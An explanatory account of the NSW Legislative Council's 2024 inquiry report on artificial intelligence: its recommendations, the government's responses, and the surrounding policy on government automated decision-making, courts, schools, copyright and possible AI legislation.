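# The NSW Legislative Council's 2024 report on artificial intelligence: findings and recommendations

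## The inquiry and the AI rules New South Wales already had

A committee of the New South Wales Legislative Council, the upper house of the state's parliament, published *Artificial intelligence in New South Wales* as its Report 63 on 25 July 2024. New South Wales (NSW) is Australia's most populous state. The report covers how residents, businesses and government agencies there use artificial intelligence (AI), what harm it could do, and whether existing law can deal with it. It makes 12 recommendations, and the state government replied to them in October 2024. The government had built up AI policies for its own agencies since 2020, and the committee had to judge how well they worked.

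### The committee and how it ran the inquiry

Portfolio Committee No. 1 (Premier and Finance), "the committee" from here on, ran the inquiry. A committee of this kind can choose its own subject, call for written submissions, question witnesses in public and publish recommendations. It cannot make law, and ministers do not have to follow its recommendations, but they do have to respond publicly. According to the media release that went out with the report, NSW Legislative Council's *Inquiry into Artificial Intelligence in New South Wales* (2024), the government had three months to do so.

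The committee referred the inquiry to itself on 27 June 2023, according to the terms of reference in the NSW Legislative Council's *Inquiry into artificial intelligence (AI) in New South Wales* (2023). The news site InnovationAus attributed the launch to the arrival of ChatGPT, the chatbot OpenAI had released seven months earlier. While still in government, the Liberal Party NSW had welcomed an earlier parliamentary inquiry into AI, chaired by its MP Ray Williams, whose scope included facial recognition, biometrics and data-analysis algorithms.

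The 2023 terms of reference covered 14 topics, from job security and earnings to human rights, democratic institutions and the experience of other countries. The two most relevant to what follows are whether current laws on privacy, discrimination, surveillance, consumer protection and similar matters were "fit for purpose", and how effective the NSW Government's own AI policies had been. The terms listed three of those policies.

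The committee received 50 submissions and one supplementary submission, and held hearings on 8 and 11 March 2024. Academics, scientists and lawyers gave evidence, along with several public watchdogs, including the Independent Commission Against Corruption and the NSW Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government agencies. The report followed about four months after the hearings.

Jeremy Buckingham of the Legalise Cannabis Party chaired the committee, with Robert Borsak of the Shooters, Fishers and Farmers Party as deputy. Labor, the governing party, had three members: Sarah Kaine, Stephen Lawrence and Cameron Murphy. Jacqui Munro and Chris Rath sat for the opposition Liberals. Murphy and Munro had replaced Bob Nanva and Damien Tudehope in August and September 2023, well before the hearings. Abigail Boyd of the Greens was a participating member, which let her question witnesses but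 not vote. Labor therefore had three of the seven votes, and its members needed the support of at least one member of another party to soften or remove a criticism of the government. The minutes appended to the report record where the members divided.

### Whose view is it?

Most of the report sets out evidence from witnesses and submissions, often at length, and this evidence often conflicts. The committee gives its own views only in the "committee comment" that closes each chapter and in the recommendations. It made no numbered findings, so the comments are the closest the inquiry came to findings.

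The Campaign for AI Safety is an Australian non-profit that wants to halt the development of certain AI capabilities. Its *Submission* (2023) to the inquiry asked NSW to prohibit the development of increasingly powerful general-purpose AI within the state. It also proposed barring government from using any model trained with more than 10²³ floating-point operations, roughly the computation used to train OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2020. These proposals were evidence to the inquiry, not the committee's position, and no such ban appears among the 12 recommendations. The committee did recommend a Chief AI Officer inside government, as InnovationAus correctly reported.

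The distinction is easy to miss because a sentence beginning "the NSW inquiry heard" can introduce almost any claim that one of dozens of organisations put in writing.

### AI, automated decisions and Robodebt

The report distinguishes four terms, three of which name a technology. Artificial intelligence is the broadest of the three and covers computer systems that do things people would ordinarily need intelligence to do, such as recognising a face or making a prediction. Machine learning is a way of building such systems in which the software picks up patterns from data, so a programmer does not have to write every rule. Generative AI, such as ChatGPT, produces new text, images, audio, video or code.

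Automated decision-making (ADM) is defined by how a system is used. The term covers any fully or partly automated system that a government uses in making decisions that affect people. Such a system may contain AI, or it may be a few lines of arithmetic.

Robodebt is a good test of where the line falls. It was an unlawful Commonwealth (federal) scheme of the late 2010s for recovering welfare payments. Australian welfare recipients reported their earnings each fortnight, while the tax office held an annual figure. The scheme's central flaw was that it divided the annual figure evenly across the fortnights and treated any mismatch as a sign of overpayment. Suppose a person earned $2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then lost the job and drew benefits for the other 13, correctly reporting no income. Their annual total of $26,000 averages out to $1,000 a fortnight. They would then appear to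 have hidden $1,000 in every fortnight on benefits, and the scheme would demand money back unless they could prove otherwise. A royal commission reported on Robodebt on 7 July 2023, ten days after the committee had referred its AI inquiry to itself, so the case was fresh in people's minds when submissions arrived that October.

Two of those submissions classified Robodebt in nearly opposite ways. Campaign for AI Safety called the scheme an example of "the misuse of AI and human oversight" and listed it among the harms AI was already causing. UNSW Allens Hub's *Inquiry into Artificial Intelligence (AI) in New South Wales* (2023), a submission from technology-law scholars at the University of New South Wales, used it as an example of "explicit programming", meaning that people had written the rule and the computer had carried it out.

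The scholars are surely right about the classification. Dividing by 26 involves no learning from data, and anyone who looked at the calculation could understand it. By the report's definitions, Robodebt was ADM without AI. The Campaign was using "AI" loosely, as newspapers do, to mean any computer system that treats people badly.

The UNSW Allens Hub went further and doubted that a legal definition of AI was of much use. It argued that defining a technology in order to regulate it works when the problem is specific to that technology, as with cloning. Australia prohibited particular cloning techniques, which it had to define, rather than the existence of human clones, which include identical twins. The harms that people associate with AI also occur without it. Faked photographs predate AI, traditional statistics can be as biased as a machine-learning model, and Robodebt spread errors on a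 huge scale with no AI involved. The Hub warned that regulators who act only where an "AI system" is present will miss problems that already exist. It preferred to update privacy, discrimination, consumer and administrative law so that each works whatever the technology.

There is still a case for keeping the distinction, and the best evidence for it is in the same submission. Some federal laws that let computers make official decisions include provisions for certifying that the system is "functioning correctly". That makes sense for a program that follows written rules, but a machine-learning system is built to reach a certain rate of accuracy, so it can fully meet its specification and still get some people's cases wrong. Discrimination law has a similar problem. A model can favour men for a job without making "being male" a condition, by using a dozen characteristics that correlate with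 being male. A legislator may not need a definition of AI to decide which harms to prevent, but whoever drafts the law needs to know when a learning system is involved.

In a smaller case resembling Robodebt, Revenue NSW, the state's tax and fines agency, unlawfully used an automated system to recover unpaid debts without human oversight between 2016 and 2019. According to iTnews' *NSW gov AI projects to face new risk regime*, the system sometimes emptied the bank accounts of vulnerable people. The Ombudsman made this public just weeks before the state announced its main safeguard for government AI.

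### The policies in force in 2024

That safeguard was one of several, none of them legislation. The government had issued an AI Strategy and an AI Ethics Policy in 2020. The strategy was a work plan with 22 action items. Digital NSW, the part of the Department of Customer Service that runs AI policy, later reported in its *Strategy Overview* that 81 per cent of them (about 18) were complete.

The Ethics Policy contained the actual standards. Digital NSW's *AI Ethics Policy* set out five requirements for any AI that an agency used:

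- It must be the most appropriate solution to a policy or service problem.
- Its use must mitigate as much potential bias as possible.
- Its use must be safe, secure and consistent with existing privacy and information-access rules.
- It must be open and transparent, so that citizens have access to efficient ways of getting a decision reviewed.
- Its decisions must always be subject to human review and intervention.

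Read against Robodebt, the last two are the ones that would have counted. But the policy covered AI, and Robodebt was not AI. (The Ethics Policy lasted until August 2026, when, as Gliddon (2026), in *NSW govt issues AI Operational Policy*, reported, a new policy replaced it and adopted Australia's national AI ethics principles.)

These principles are too general to guide project managers in their daily work, and the AI Assurance Framework was meant to fill that gap. The strategy had promised a panel of outside experts, and in 2021 the government named 11 to an advisory committee. iTnews' *NSW govt names inaugural AI committee members* called the committee the first of its kind for any federal, state or territory government in Australia. The committee helped develop the framework, which became mandatory in March 2022.

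The framework was a self-assessment in which an agency examined the risks of its own project, looking at the data the system would use and the kinds of decisions it would produce. The agency then decided how to reduce those risks and rated what remained. When the framework was announced, iTnews described it as covering "bespoke" AI systems. By 2024 the department described a broader duty, which applied whenever an agency designed, developed, deployed, bought or used a system with AI components. The framework was optional for local councils.

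What happened after the self-assessment is less clear, and the government's own witness had trouble explaining it. Laura Christie spoke for the Department of Customer Service at the March hearings, and in April the department sent the committee corrections to several of her answers. Those corrections, in the department's *Answers to Questions on Notice* (2024), give the most useful account of the rules. There were two routes to outside scrutiny.

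Projects worth more than $5 million, and any project paid for by the Digital Restart Fund (a state fund for digital projects), went through the NSW ICT Assurance Framework. The framework covers government investment in information technology generally and was not designed around AI. Digital NSW was still working to build AI assurance into it. The department said this would give the government "increased visibility" of where it was using AI, which suggests that its knowledge had been incomplete until then.

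The second depended on risk. Agencies were responsible for applying the framework themselves to smaller projects and systems already in operation. If an agency had taken its precautions and still rated the risk as mid-range or higher, it had to submit its assessment to the AI Review Committee, a panel of government, industry and academic experts set up in 2022.

The law firm Gilbert + Tobin gives a slightly different account in its guide, *NSW Government Artificial Intelligence Assurance Framework*, which says that projects above $5 million went to the AI review body itself. For 2024, the department's version deserves more weight because the department ran the system and had just corrected the record. The rule changed again later that year, when the Assurance Framework was revised and became the AI Assessment Framework. According to the NSW Government's *New AI Framework upholds safe use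 of transformative technology*, a project then went to the Review Committee if it was likely to cost more than $5 million and was also assessed as higher risk.

The Review Committee could only advise, whichever route a project took. Gilbert + Tobin noted that an agency was supposed to record its reasons if it chose not to follow a recommendation. The committee, now led by Edward Santow of the University of Technology Sydney, reviews systems that the assessment rates as high or critical risk. Its guidance is still advisory, and Digital NSW's *AI Review Committee* states that agencies keep "full decision-making authority and accountability".

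In 2024, roadside cameras in New South Wales photographed passing drivers, and software picked out images that seemed to show someone holding a phone. A person checked those images before any fine went out. The Department of Education was also trialling a generative AI chatbot, NSWEduChat, in public schools.

The limits of self-assessment came up at a hearing, in questions about police use of facial recognition. Boyd said she had asked police officials about a particular facial recognition technology that had shown some racial bias in American examples, and they had told her they had done no bias testing. She wanted to know whether such a system would have gone through a self-assessment in which the police "ticked it off themselves as being not risky". Under the rules as the NSW Department of Customer Service described them, that could happen to any system that cost less than $5 million,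 received no money from the Digital Restart Fund and scored below mid-range in the agency's own rating. The department did not say whether it had happened in this case and suggested that she ask the police.

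## What the committee found about opportunities and risks

The two main economic forecasts in the committee's report both depend on how readily people adopt the technology. The Tech Council of Australia, an industry lobby group, expected generative AI to be worth $45 billion a year to the country by 2030 if adoption was slow and $115 billion if it was fast. That is roughly 2 to 4 per cent of Australia's annual output at the time, which was around $2.7 trillion.

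The NSW Productivity Commission, which advises the state government on economic reform, modelled an optimistic scenario in which emerging technologies were widely adopted. Gross state product was 11.8 per cent higher by 2034-35 in that scenario, which is not a prediction. If the gain built up evenly over a decade, it would add about one percentage point to growth every year, which is a lot for a rich economy. But "emerging technologies" includes far more than AI, and the 11.8 per cent figure does not separate out AI's share.

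### Jobs, tasks and who gains

The committee heard the view that AI would change people's tasks more than it would eliminate their jobs, and found this encouraging. For example, a bookkeeper might stop typing in invoices and spend the time advising clients. The Campaign for AI Safety, which wanted NSW to halt the most powerful systems, warned about inequality instead.

Both views could be right. If software takes over half the tasks in every job at a firm, the firm may keep everyone and do more work, or it may keep half the staff. Even if nobody loses a job, the gains can still go mostly to whoever owns the software.

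Stefan Hajkowicz, who works on technology strategy at CSIRO, the national science agency, was more uneasy than the committee. He told the 8 March hearing that "what Uber did to taxis" could start to happen to knowledge work, which employs a huge number of people in the state (NSW Parliament, *Report on Proceedings Before Portfolio Committee No. 1*, 2024). He pointed to the falling share prices of the picture agencies Shutterstock and Getty Images, and to fashion photographers, whose clients could now generate a shot of any clothes in any place.

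Stephen Lawrence, a Labor member, asked Hajkowicz whether a graphic design company of two or three people might disappear. Hajkowicz called that plausible. He also described a better outcome, in which the company automates part of its work and starts serving clients in America or Europe. That could work for some firms, but it is less likely to work for all of them, because a small studio in America can use the same tools to win clients in Sydney.

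He also said Australia was becoming a "downstream user of AI built elsewhere". The United Kingdom was already looking at whether Google, Microsoft and OpenAI could dominate the market, and Hajkowicz asked what would happen if they then changed their prices. This matters for the forecasts because a productivity gain in Sydney adds less to incomes there if a growing part of it goes overseas in software fees.

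### Bias and facial recognition

Bias often enters an AI system through its data. A system that learns from a company's past hiring will tend to repeat the company's preferences. With facial recognition, a wrong match can bring the wrong person under police suspicion. If the system makes more mistakes with darker skin, people with darker skin will be falsely suspected more often. This was the background to Abigail Boyd's complaint that police had told her they had done no bias testing.

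The NSW Bar Association wanted the law to prohibit some uses of AI outright. The Australian Human Rights Commission wanted a moratorium on facial recognition. It had called for one in 2021, in a report led by Edward Santow, then Human Rights Commissioner and now head of the state's AI Review Committee. The 2021 proposal covered only facial recognition used in decisions with legal or similarly serious effects on people, or in other ways that put human rights at high risk, and would have lasted until parliaments legislated proper safeguards.

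The committee shared the concern but recommended neither a ban nor a moratorium. Instead, it wanted the government to work out which existing laws already covered AI and where the gaps were. There is a sensible argument for reviewing the law first, since a hasty ban can catch harmless uses, such as unlocking a phone. The weakness is that agencies can keep using the technology during the review, whereas a moratorium would make them wait until safeguards exist.

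A federal committee, the Senate's Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence, raised some of the same concerns four months later. *Parliamentary inquiry finds AI could threaten public safety* (Muscat, 2024) reports that the committee was concerned about the use of AI for social scoring (rating citizens on their behaviour) and for compiling facial recognition databases. Like the NSW committee, it could only make recommendations, and it called for laws to regulate high-risk uses across the whole economy.

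### Deepfakes and disinformation

Deepfakes are realistic fake images, recordings or videos of people, made with AI. Hajkowicz said generative AI had raised the security risk because it could imitate how a particular person looks and writes. Someone, possibly a foreign power, could use it to deceive many people at once or to target a single victim.

Lawrence cited a widely shared video of a chant outside the Sydney Opera House on 9 October 2023. He said police analysis had found that a subtitle on the video was wrong. He did not know whether a person or a machine had written the subtitle, and neither CSIRO witness could tell him. Anyone who believed it was misled either way, which supports the UNSW Allens Hub's argument that many "AI harms" also happen without AI.

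Lawrence asked how to prepare the public for this. Hajkowicz suggested education, better detection tools and watermarks, which are signals embedded in an image or video to show that AI made it. Watermarking was voluntary under the federal government's plans, but Hajkowicz thought requiring it might be worth considering, especially around elections, because anyone who left the watermark off would at least have done something clearly wrong.

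A watermark rule is hard to enforce because investigators can't always tell what was made with AI. "A lot of what is gen AI created we cannot detect," one witness told the committee. The rule works well on companies that intend to obey it, but someone faking a politician's voice the night before an election won't add a watermark. If investigators cannot show that the recording came from AI, they cannot show that it needed one. The committee was also worried about disinformation, and its most direct response was to recommend a public education campaign.

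### Privacy and responsibility

Privacy law in some places gives people a "right to be forgotten", which lets them require an organisation to delete the data it holds about them. Cameron Murphy, another Labor member, asked how that would work with AI. Paul Tyler, who leads CSIRO's data privacy team, said it mostly did not. An ordinary database keeps a person's details in a record that somebody can find and erase, but in a trained model, what was learned from the data is spread across an enormous set of numbers. Tyler knew of no technical solution. Researchers had tried to remove information from large models, he said, but it would only appear to be gone until someone asked in a clever enough way.

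If data cannot be reliably deleted from a model, privacy protections have to apply before the data goes in. The NSW courts later made a rule based on that principle. The committee shared the concern about privacy but did not propose new limits on what data companies could put into a model.

Murphy also asked who should be accountable for the harm when AI causes an accident. Hajkowicz replied that AI cannot be accountable because it is not a person, but the people who built it can be, and so can someone who misuses a system for a purpose it wasn't meant for. He mentioned a recent Canadian case that Air Canada lost after it tried to blame its chatbot for giving wrong information about airfares.

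That case was easy because Air Canada had put the chatbot on its own website. Lawrence asked about a harder case, in which somebody invents a tool, releases it for free and later learns that people are using it to do harm. Hajkowicz thought anyone who knows about the harm should stop and fix it, but conceded that the makers of some models say they can't. They may be right about a model that thousands of people have already downloaded.

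### Catastrophic risk

Good Ancestors Policy, an Australian group that works on long-term and catastrophic risks, warned the inquiry that AI could help people engineer pathogens. Most people who might want a biological weapon lack the specialist knowledge to make one, and the fear is that an AI system could supply it. Hajkowicz ranked fears of human extinction low among the risks of AI.

These positions differ more in tone than in substance. An engineered pandemic could kill millions of people without coming near extinction, so a person can doubt that extinction is likely and still worry about a pandemic. Hajkowicz's own evidence also included much of the basis for the pathogen argument. He told the committee that general-purpose models can be adapted to tasks "the inventors did not even envisage", and he named "a ChatGPT but without guardrails" as a core risk for 2024 and 2025. He also saw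 "no turning off this AI technology development pathway", which rules out the remedy that the Campaign for AI Safety was asking for. Ranking extinction as a low risk therefore does not rebut Good Ancestors' warning about pathogens, though none of this evidence shows that the warning was right.

The committee does not address the question in its comments, so it is unclear whether the members agreed with Hajkowicz, considered it a federal responsibility or gave priority to other issues. The federal Senate committee did comment in November 2024, saying that AI could cause "catastrophic harm" because people did not fully understand what the technology could do, according to Muscat.

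The evidence on everyday use has become outdated fastest. In March 2024, Hajkowicz was explaining to committee members that GPT-4 was the model behind ChatGPT. At the time, the state's school chatbot was on trial in 16 schools. By mid-2026, every public school student from Year 5 up had access to it, and at least six NSW courts and tribunals had rules on generative AI.

### Teachers and the school chatbot

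Recommendation 2 concerned training teachers to use AI. The government did not reject it, and rejected only one of the 12 recommendations overall. The case for training is that students were going to use AI whether or not anyone taught them how, and a teacher who has never seen a chatbot invent a fact will find it hard to warn a class about it.

The most visible thing to follow was the tool itself. As NSW Department of Education's *NSWEduChat* recounts, the trial began in Term 1 of 2024 for staff and students in Years 5 to 12 and grew to 50 schools in Term 2. The department then opened the chatbot to all its staff during Terms 3 and 4, so many teachers got access at about the time the government was writing its reply to the committee. (A later government announcement puts the teachers' rollout in 2025.)

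Students had to wait another year. *State-wide rollout of purpose-built AI learning tool* (Bowman, 2025) reported the plan that September, and iTnews' *NSW Education AI tool set to launch for students from October* gave the starting date as 14 October. South Australia was due to extend its chatbot, EdChat, to all public high schools one day earlier.

Unlike ChatGPT, the student version is supposed to reply with guiding questions instead of full answers, so a student who asks for an essay should be asked what they want to argue. According to the NSW Government's *NSW to roll out purpose-built AI education tool to all public school*, the most common uses in the trial included feedback on writing, brainstorming and turning lesson content into a quiz. The tool is free, which the government presented as a way to narrow the gap between students who have good technology at home and those who don't.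 The department keeps the data in Australia and still restricts students' use of other generative AI on its networks. Staff can access most of the free alternatives, though the department does not endorse them.

The evidence that the tool works is weak. Teachers said it saved them time, principals in the trial schools liked it, and students said it helped them understand their work. These are users' opinions, published by the government that built the tool, and they do not measure whether anyone learned more. Saving a teacher an hour of writing permission slips may well be reason enough to have the tool, even if it does not improve learning.

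Giving staff access to NSWEduChat also doesn't train them to use it. The department warns that the tool may be inaccurate and makes staff responsible for checking its output. This relies heavily on teachers' judgement, which recommendation 2 was meant to improve.

### Copyright and AI training

Recommendation 3 asked the state government to lobby for copyright protection. The state could do little more, because copyright in Australia is federal law. Developers train generative models on huge collections of text, images and music, much of it owned by people who never agreed to its use and were not paid. The photographers and designers in Hajkowicz's evidence could thus lose out both when a company copied their work and when the resulting model competed with them.

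The Senate committee strongly agreed with them. Muscat reported that it described the "unprecedented theft" of creative workers' output by multinational technology companies and urged the federal government to keep consulting on remedies such as a payment mechanism.

In 2025 the federal Productivity Commission, which is separate from the NSW one, raised the possibility of a copyright exception for text and data mining. It would have let developers copy protected works to train AI without permission. The federal Attorney-General, Michelle Rowland, ruled out the exception that October. She also asked a standing group of copyright and technology representatives to consider whether Australia needed a paid collective licensing scheme, so that developers would pay through a shared system instead of negotiating with each author.

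Refusing a new exception was broadly what the committee had wanted, but creative industries had campaigned hard against the exception, and NSW probably deserves little of the credit. The refusal also settled less than it seemed to, because it left in place a law that mainly governs copying in Australia. If Australians mostly use AI built elsewhere, as Hajkowicz said, then most of the copying happens elsewhere too. A songwriter in Newcastle whose work went into a model trained in California has to rely on American law, which may not protect them.

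### Courts and access to justice

In Recommendation 4, the committee said that the government should explore how AI could improve access to justice, and that judges should keep their discretion. A chatbot that can explain a form or organise documents could help people who have to represent themselves because they cannot afford a lawyer. But the committee did not want software to decide cases, because that requires weighing evidence and circumstances.

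The clearest rules since then have come from the courts, which are independent of the government. The Chief Justice, Andrew Bell, issued a practice note on generative AI in November 2024 and revised it in January 2025, before it took effect on 3 February. The text binds both lawyers and people without lawyers. The District Court of NSW's *Generative AI Practice Note* (2024) adopts it in full.

Someone suing a builder without a lawyer may use a chatbot to put together a chronology, summarise documents or draft their written argument. If they use it for the argument, they must state in the document that every case and law they cite exists, is accurate and is relevant. They can't rely solely on another AI tool to check this. These rules are meant to prevent "hallucinations", the plausible but invented citations that chatbots sometimes produce.

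The rules for evidence are much stricter. A litigant may not have a chatbot write their affidavit (a sworn written statement) or rephrase it to sound stronger, and the affidavit must state that they did not. They may use generative AI for preparatory work. They may also use tools that only correct spelling or translate, because the practice note does not count these as generative AI. An expert witness generally needs the court's permission before using generative AI to draft any part of a report.

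Another rule covers confidential material, such as documents under a suppression order or obtained by subpoena. Nobody may enter this material into a generative AI program unless they are satisfied that it will stay in a controlled environment, be used only for that case and never be used to train a model. Given Tyler's evidence about forgetting, it is right to apply the restriction before the material is entered.

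*Guidelines Gen AI* states more bluntly that judges should not use generative AI to formulate their reasons, to analyse the evidence beforehand, or to edit or proofread a draft judgment. On judicial discretion, the courts therefore went at least as far as the committee asked.

There has been less progress on access to justice. The practice note permits self-represented people to use AI, but not to help them write their own account clearly, which is where many of them need it most. The courts have a good reason for this restriction, because a judge has to know that an affidavit contains the witness's own recollection, and a chatbot asked to improve one may add a detail or remove a doubt without anyone noticing. Still, the restriction leaves litigants who can't afford a solicitor with only a spellchecker to help them draft their affidavits.

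Other courts followed. Local Court of NSW's *Practice Note* (2026) adopted the same rules from 12 January 2026 for the court that handles the state's smaller civil claims and most of its criminal cases. By 14 May, Law Society of NSW's *Court Protocols on AI* (2026) also listed protocols for the Land and Environment Court, the Civil and Administrative Tribunal and the Personal Injury Commission. The rules may change, because the Supreme Court's note provides for periodic reviews to keep up with the technology.

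### The public education campaign

The government rejected only one recommendation, Recommendation 6, which called for a campaign to teach the public about AI. Before the report was final, a committee member had moved to delete the recommendation, but the motion failed.

The argument for a campaign came from the hearing, where Hajkowicz said people should know that what they saw online "could be completely fake". Because detection tools worked poorly and watermarks were voluntary, public scepticism was one of the few defences left. The committee supported the idea and also included public education among the tasks of the new bodies it proposed.

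It is unclear how much good a campaign would have done. Specific advice goes out of date quickly. A poster telling people to count the fingers in a photograph would have been useful in 2023 but misleading soon afterwards, once image generators could draw hands properly. General advice to distrust what you see lasts longer, but it also makes it easier for a politician caught on a genuine recording to call it a deepfake and expect some people to believe the claim. The advice most likely to last is about checking where something came from, for example by ringing a relative back on their usual number before sending them money.

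## Rules for government AI, legislation and national consistency

The NSW Ombudsman had three objections to the AI Assurance Framework, the self-assessment that agencies had to complete for their AI projects. It applied only to new projects, few projects went to outside review, and many automated decision-making (ADM) systems fell outside its definition of AI. A program that doesn't learn from data can still harm people, for instance by emptying their bank accounts.

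### Three systems the framework could miss

The Department of Customer Service told the committee that agencies were responsible for applying the framework to systems already in operation. This seems to answer the Ombudsman, but nothing prompted agencies to assess those older systems. A project team normally does the self-assessment before launch, and somebody can ask for the paperwork when the project requests its budget or is about to launch. A system switched on in 2019, for example, three years before the framework became mandatory, would have passed both points and would no longer have a project team.

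The framework did not cover systems without AI, such as one that compares two numbers and sends a letter if they differ, no matter how many letters the system sent or how much money they demanded. Revenue NSW's debt recovery system, which ran unlawfully from 2016, could have fallen outside the framework both because it was old and because it seems to have followed fixed rules.

The duty to assess AI systems is harder to meet for purchased software. For example, a public hospital might have bought a recruitment program in 2021 to store job applications, and a routine update in 2024 might have added a feature that ranks the candidates. By then the duty extended to any agency using a system with AI components, so the hospital should have done an assessment. But it hadn't bought anything new or started a project, and the supplier may have made the change on its own servers, so quite possibly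 nobody at the hospital knew that the framework covered the program.

The later version of the framework did not obviously ease the shortage of outside review, because it added a $5 million price threshold to the risk test. A $300,000 tool for ranking reports about children in danger could have qualified for review under the old rule but not the new one. Price is a poor guide to harm, since the calculation at the centre of Robodebt was simple enough to fit in a spreadsheet. Digital NSW now describes the AI Review Committee's work by risk rating, so the price threshold may have been removed.

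Recommendation 1 was to build the framework into procurement policy. The duty to assess already covered purchases, so this could mainly add a point at which somebody can refuse to sign. An agency could require the supplier to answer its questions before it pays, and the contract could require the supplier to give notice before turning on an AI feature. That would deal with the hospital's problem for new purchases. It would also cover some older systems when their contracts come up for renewal, though for a seven-year contract signed in 2019 that would not be until 2026.

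The recommendation would not affect software that an agency wrote itself, and it would not affect systems without AI unless the framework's scope also changed. The government did not reject it, but accepting it in full would still not have resolved the Ombudsman's third objection.

### How many systems are there?

Nobody could say how much the framework missed without knowing what agencies were using. In March 2024, the month of the committee's hearings, the Ombudsman published a study that tried to find out. Researchers from the ARC Centre of Excellence for Automated Decision-Making and Society, a federally funded group of universities, surveyed state agencies and local councils, searched public documents and interviewed officials about particular systems.

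They identified 275 ADM systems that NSW public bodies were using or planning to use, according to the trade publication FST Media, which called the result the state's first map of its kind. The study counted systems whether or not they used AI, and included councils, for which the Assurance Framework was optional.

The figure of 275 is best read as a minimum, because an agency that doesn't know what its software does can't report it, and one that ignores a survey isn't counted. The figure is also a poor measure of scale, since a system that issues a million fines counts the same as one that sorts a council's tree-removal applications. FST Media reported that the study raised concern about how little the public could see and about agencies not being required to publish the information.

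Recommendation 5 addressed that directly, but only called for the government to consider a public register of ADM systems. A register built on the study's definition would cover all three of the systems above, because the definition depends on whether a system plays a part in decisions about people, regardless of its age, its design or how the agency acquired it. It is therefore a much better answer to the Ombudsman than recommendation 1 on coverage, but a weaker one on safety, because it would disclose that a system exists without requiring anyone to test it.

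The government preferred to list only high-risk uses. There is a reasonable case for this. A full register would include hundreds of routine entries that staff would have to write and update, and high-risk systems would be hard to find among them. Publishing too much about a fraud-detection system could also help people evade it. A duty to register everything can also fail. The United Kingdom made a register of algorithmic tools mandatory for central government departments in February 2024, but months later it held only a handful of entries.

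If each agency decides which of its uses are high-risk, the list has the same weakness as the self-assessment. An agency that sees its debt-collection program as routine administration will leave it off. Outsiders most need to find systems like this, because nobody inside the agency has noticed the danger. A better compromise might be a register with one line for every system, giving its purpose and the law it operates under, and a full account only for the risky ones. That would take little work per entry and would not reveal how any fraud check works.

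It is unclear whether the government has published even the shorter list. Amendments to the federal Privacy Act, passed in 2024, require federal agencies and larger companies, such as banks, to describe in their privacy policies the automated decisions that could significantly affect people. The requirement starts on 10 December 2026. It does not cover NSW agencies, such as the state's fines agency, because they come under the state's own privacy law.

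### Does the state need an AI Act?

The rules described so far are policy, which the government can change or ignore without parliament's approval. Several witnesses discussed whether NSW needed a dedicated AI Act instead. Lyria Bennett Moses, a technology-law scholar at the University of New South Wales, thought AI was too unstable a category to regulate. The Business Council of Australia, which represents large companies, said the law should target harms. The NSW Bar Association accepted AI-specific law where gaps remained in existing law.

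*An AI Act must define AI.* This is hard to dispute, because the definition settles who has duties under the Act.

Bennett Moses' main point was that no definition of AI will work, because a narrow one misses harmful systems and soon goes out of date, while a broad one includes spreadsheets. The European Union's AI Act, which came into force a week after the committee reported, partly supports her. Its definition is not meant to cover systems that only follow rules written by people, so it would have missed Robodebt, and European officials still had to publish guidelines in 2025 to explain what counted as AI. But the EU did write a definition and pass a law. Employment law also still works, even though courts have argued for a century over who is an "employee". Her argument shows that a definition would be awkward and incomplete, but not that it can't work.

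The argument that the harms also occur without AI suited the Business Council's members, who would have to comply with any new Act, but it is largely right, as Robodebt shows.

General laws may not be enough to deal with harms caused by AI, even when they apply. Suppose a woman suspects that a model rejected her job application because of her sex. Discrimination law covers her case, but she may be unable to prove discrimination, because the employer doesn't know why the model ranked her low and the supplier won't say. A duty to test such models and keep the results would help her, and the law creating that duty would have to define the systems it covers. The Bar Association's position leaves room for legislation to fill this sort of gap.

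The three witnesses' positions were closer than they sound, because each depended on knowing where existing laws fall short, and nobody had worked that out. Bennett Moses wanted to update those laws, which requires finding where they fail. The Business Council's approach works only if existing laws cover the harms, and the Bar Association's depends on knowing which gaps remain.

In recommendation 8, the committee asked for a "regulatory gap analysis", a review of existing law that it preferred to a ban or a moratorium. This was a sensible choice given the evidence, although it also let the committee avoid taking a side. The risk is that the review never happens or never ends, and that waiting for it becomes a reason to do nothing.

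### When the law names a person

Many Acts say that a named official "may" do something if "satisfied" that certain facts are true. For example, an Act might say that a Commissioner may order a bank to hand over a debtor's money if satisfied that the debtor has not paid. The analysis would need to address gaps such as whether the agency can have a computer issue these orders.

When a computer issues an order by itself, the first difficulty is whether anybody was satisfied. The Full Federal Court considered a related problem in *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* in 2018. An official had used a computer template to produce a letter that appeared to let a taxpayer off the interest on his tax debt if he paid a lump sum. After he paid, the tax office said the letter was a mistake and it still wanted the interest. The judges found for the tax office by two to one. The majority held that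 there had been no decision to waive the interest, because nobody had gone through the mental process of reaching one. This federal case about one letter does not settle what every NSW Act means, but the same reasoning plainly poses a problem for orders that a computer issues by itself.

Delegation is unlikely to solve the problem. Commissioners can usually delegate their powers to staff, but it is not clear that they can delegate them to a program.

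The agency might then have an official approve each batch at the end of the process. If she approves 1,000 orders in an hour, she has 3.6 seconds for each, and it is doubtful that she has been satisfied of anything about an individual debtor in that time. It is legally much safer if the computer collects the facts and she reads them, but then the agency loses most of the savings.

The word "may" normally means that the Commissioner has a choice, and might decide not to issue an order against a debtor who has just lost a job. A program that issues an order every time the conditions are met does not allow for that choice.

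Parliament can fix some of this by changing the law. Federal social security law, for example, lets the department use computer programs to make decisions and treats the results as decisions of the department's head. This establishes who made the decision, but it doesn't make the program's rule correct or solve the problem of discretion. A careful amendment would specify which decisions a computer may make and leave those that need judgement to people.

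None of these steps depends on whether the computer uses AI, so Bennett Moses was right in this case. An AI Act, or a gap analysis limited to AI, could leave this gap open.

### What a state can regulate

NSW could not solve every problem with AI on its own, because the Commonwealth is responsible for copyright, corporations, telecommunications, social security, most private-sector employment law, and privacy in federal agencies and larger companies. The state runs the police, public schools and hospitals. It also makes planning and workplace safety law, most criminal law, and the privacy rules for its own agencies. Both levels legislate on discrimination and consumer protection. If a valid federal law conflicts with a state law, the federal law prevails.

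This division explains much about the report. The state can already restrict its own police's use of facial recognition, but it can only lobby the federal government on copyright. A company that sells the same product in every state would also have good reason to want to avoid six different AI Acts.

Recommendation 7 therefore called for a consistent national approach, with NSW working alongside the Commonwealth and the other states. Governments had already begun this work for their own use of AI. In June 2024, a month before the committee reported, the federal, state and territory governments agreed on the National Framework for the Assurance of AI in Government. It drew on the NSW framework and set out common practices under Australia's eight AI ethics principles, with sections on governance, data, risk, standards and procurement. The national framework is not legislation, and each government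 applies it in its own way. It is also likely to share some of the NSW framework's gaps, such as not covering systems that contain no AI.

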